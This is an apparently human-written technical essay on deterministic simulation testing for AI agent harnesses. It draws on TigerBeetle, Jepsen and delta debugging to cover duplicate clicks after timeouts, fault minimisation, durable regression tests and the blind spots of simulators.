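| Simulated time | Event |
|---|---|
| 40.0 s | The harness sends action 12, a click on "Submit" |
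| 40.1 s | The desktop performs the click and saves a claim, and a fault delays its reply by six seconds |
| 45.0 s | The harness stops waiting and sends action 12 again |
| 45.1 s | The desktop performs the click again and saves a second claim |
| 46.1 s | The first reply arrives |

The harness treated a timeout as proof that the click had not happened. Antithesis' *A distributed systems reliability glossary* calls a timeout an indefinite error, because the operation may have happened, may happen later, or may never happen. After a definite error, such as a refused connection, the harness can safely resend the click.

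The seed also produced 15 other faults, and the developer doesn't know whether they matter. To find out, the simulator saves all 16 as a list, with entries such as "delay the reply to action 12 by six seconds", and reruns the task with only half of them. If the bug still appears, it discards the other half and keeps halving the list until one fault remains. If neither half is enough, the bug needs faults from both, so the simulator tries removing smaller groups. Each attempt takes only one run because, unlike in tests of a live agent, the outcome doesn't depend on chance.

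This is a form of delta debugging. In *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input*, Hildebrandt and Zeller (2000) used it to cut a sequence of 95 user actions that crashed the Mozilla browser down to three. They also reduced an 896-line web page to the single line that caused a failure. In the harness example, the same method can shorten the script to opening the form and clicking "Submit".

TigerBeetle's *Random Fuzzy Thoughts* (2023) describes a cruder method that needs less code. Each run gets a limited supply of random bytes, and when the bytes run out, the simulated network stops failing. The developer tries seeds with smaller and smaller supplies until the bug no longer appears. The smallest run that still fails may differ considerably from the original, but it is usually easier to understand.

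A good repair is to send the action's number with each click, so that the program that performs clicks on the desktop can ignore repeats, much as payment services do. The developer then reruns all 10,000 seeds, including 4127. The repaired harness may still click twice if that program keeps the numbers only in memory and restarts between the two requests. A simulator that injects restarts should find this bug.

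### Turning seeds into regression tests

A regression test checks that an old bug has not come back. Rerunning seed 4127 after every change does this only while the code stays nearly the same.

Suppose the developer later makes the harness take one extra screenshot at the start. The simulator draws a random number for that screenshot, which shifts all the later draws, so the six-second delay might now affect a harmless scroll. The seed would then pass even if someone had reintroduced the bug. Because a seed alone does not identify a test, TigerBeetle recommends saving the exact version of the code with each seed. Using separate random-number generators for the harness and the faults helps a seed keep producing the same test as the code changes, but any change in the number or order of events can still produce a different one.

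Saving the list of faults lasts longer than saving the seed, but the extra screenshot could also turn action 12 into action 13. The most durable test describes the situation in terms of what the program is doing. TigerBeetle's example turns off all random faults, drops one kind of message until the database reaches a certain state, and then lets the messages through. The simulator handles all the routine traffic in between. For the duplicate claim, such a test could be:

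```python
def test_late_reply_to_submit():
    sim = Simulation(random_faults=False)
    fault = sim.after_first_click_on("Submit").delay_reply(
        sim.harness.click_timeout + 1)
    sim.run("expense claim")
    assert fault.happened
    assert len(sim.desktop.claims) == 1
```

The delay depends on the harness's timeout, so the test still works if someone raises the timeout from five seconds to ten. Without the first assertion, the test would pass even if the button had been renamed and the fault never occurred.

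The harness needs new seeds as well as saved scenarios, because each code change can introduce new bugs. S2 runs simulations on every proposed change and thousands more every night. For a small harness, a few thousand seeds per change and a longer run overnight would be a sensible start.

### Faults that the simulator leaves out

A simulator can find only bugs that its tasks and faults can trigger. The database TigerBeetle is a good test of this limit because it already had an unusually thorough simulator when the company behind it paid Kyle Kingsbury to test it from outside with Jepsen, his testing library. *TigerBeetle 0.16.11* (Kingsbury, 2025) reports seven crashes and two safety problems, one of them trivial.

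The serious safety problem was that searches with two or more conditions often left out results, even when every machine was healthy. In one case, a search that should have returned nine transfers returned one. TigerBeetle's *Fuzzer Blind Spots (Meet Jepsen!)* (2025) explains why all four of its randomized tests that searched the database, including its main simulator, missed the bug. Two never combined conditions, and the other two created records in such a regular pattern that matching records always sat next to each other in each index. The faulty code runs only when the database has to skip over records, so the tests never ran it. After the developers switched to random records and searches, testing found the bug easily.

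Two of the crashes came from damaged disks. The simulator tested disk damage by corrupting whole sectors, which made a checksum fail and triggered a repair. Kingsbury instead flipped single bits. Some were in unused space that the checksum did not cover, and a later check then crashed the program. Three other crashes happened during upgrades between versions, which TigerBeetle had no randomized tests for.

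Kingsbury still attributes much of TigerBeetle's robustness to its simulation and other automated tests, and the developers quickly extended those tests to reproduce the bugs he found. The report therefore supports the method while also showing its limits.

Harness simulators can easily have similar gaps. If every simulated run ends normally before the reset, the simulator never tests a reset after a crash. A simulated desktop can also accept actions that would fail on a real one. One of the harness faults Yang and colleagues found was a drag with a duration of zero. A simulated desktop that accepted any drag would not have exposed this fault, and a developer who knew to reject such drags would probably not have written the bug.

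Eaton quotes Wilson's warning that a simulator can appear to test a great deal while exploring very little. At FoundationDB, most of the work on the simulator went into finding what the tests were missing and improving them. A simple precaution is to list situations that should occur at least once in 10,000 seeds, such as a crash during grading or a model reply that arrives after the run has ended. If one never occurs, the simulator needs work, even if every seed passes.

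### Adding a real browser or desktop

A simulated form can test the harness's retries, records and resets, but not whether a click opens the right menu in LibreOffice. That test requires the real application, which is hard to control from the simulator. For example, a browser has many processes and threads, and the operating system decides when each one runs, even if the page has a virtual clock.

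A deterministic hypervisor could in principle run the harness, the browser, local websites and a scripted model in one virtual machine. This looks promising, but everything would share a single core, and software that needs a graphics processor may not work. The hypervisor would also have to control everything the test interacts with, so the test still could not use live websites.

Most teams will probably do better with two separate tests, one deterministic and one not. *A Descent Into the Vörtex* (2025) explains that TigerBeetle's simulator replaces the real network and disk code and does not cover the thin layers that connect other programming languages to the database. TigerBeetle's second test suite, Vortex, deliberately gives up determinism. It runs the finished programs, sends their traffic through a proxy that can delay, lose or corrupt it, and kills or pauses machines. Vortex found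 two bugs in its first four months.

For a harness, the equivalent is a nightly run of a few known-good solutions on real virtual machines, with a proxy that slows down pages and model replies. The developer can't repeat these runs from a seed, so the harness must record them in full. When one fails, the developer should add the missing fault to the simulator and check that some seed now reproduces the failure.

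### What developers have tried on agents

Several tools already apply parts of this method to agents. Flow AI's *Testing* describes a mode in which a script replaces the model's decisions while the tool calls and routing between agents run for real. Attest's *Simulation Runtime* offers simulated users and tools, adds random errors and delays, and can repeat a test many times to collect statistics. pkg.go.dev's *testkit* (2026), a package for testing an open-source agent, is the closest to the full method. It combines planned faults with seeded inputs and a clock that the test controls, so a failing run repeats exactly.

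AWS advises companies to test how their agents handle tool errors, timeouts and empty search results, and to keep known failures as regression tests. *Chaos By Design*, AI Council's summary of a conference talk, describes a deterministic simulation for agents that investigate faults in distributed systems. This simulation tests the agents' decisions rather than the harness.

| Part of the method | Status for agents |
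|---|---|
| Scripted model with real tool calls | In use, for example at Flow AI |
| Injected tool errors and delays | In use, for example in Attest |
| Seeded faults with a controlled clock | In use in the package on pkg.go.dev |
| Simulated desktop with late clicks and stale screenshots | Proposal |
| Automatic checks on grading and resets under faults | Proposal |
| Browser and harness together in a deterministic virtual machine | Proposal |

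The first three rows cite mostly product documentation, which shows that the tools exist but is weak evidence of how many bugs the tools catch. The case for the proposals rests on the results from databases. I expect much of that success to carry over to retries, timeouts and resets, because these are ordinary distributed-systems problems. It is less likely to carry over to desktop applications, because the simulator can only imitate their behavior.
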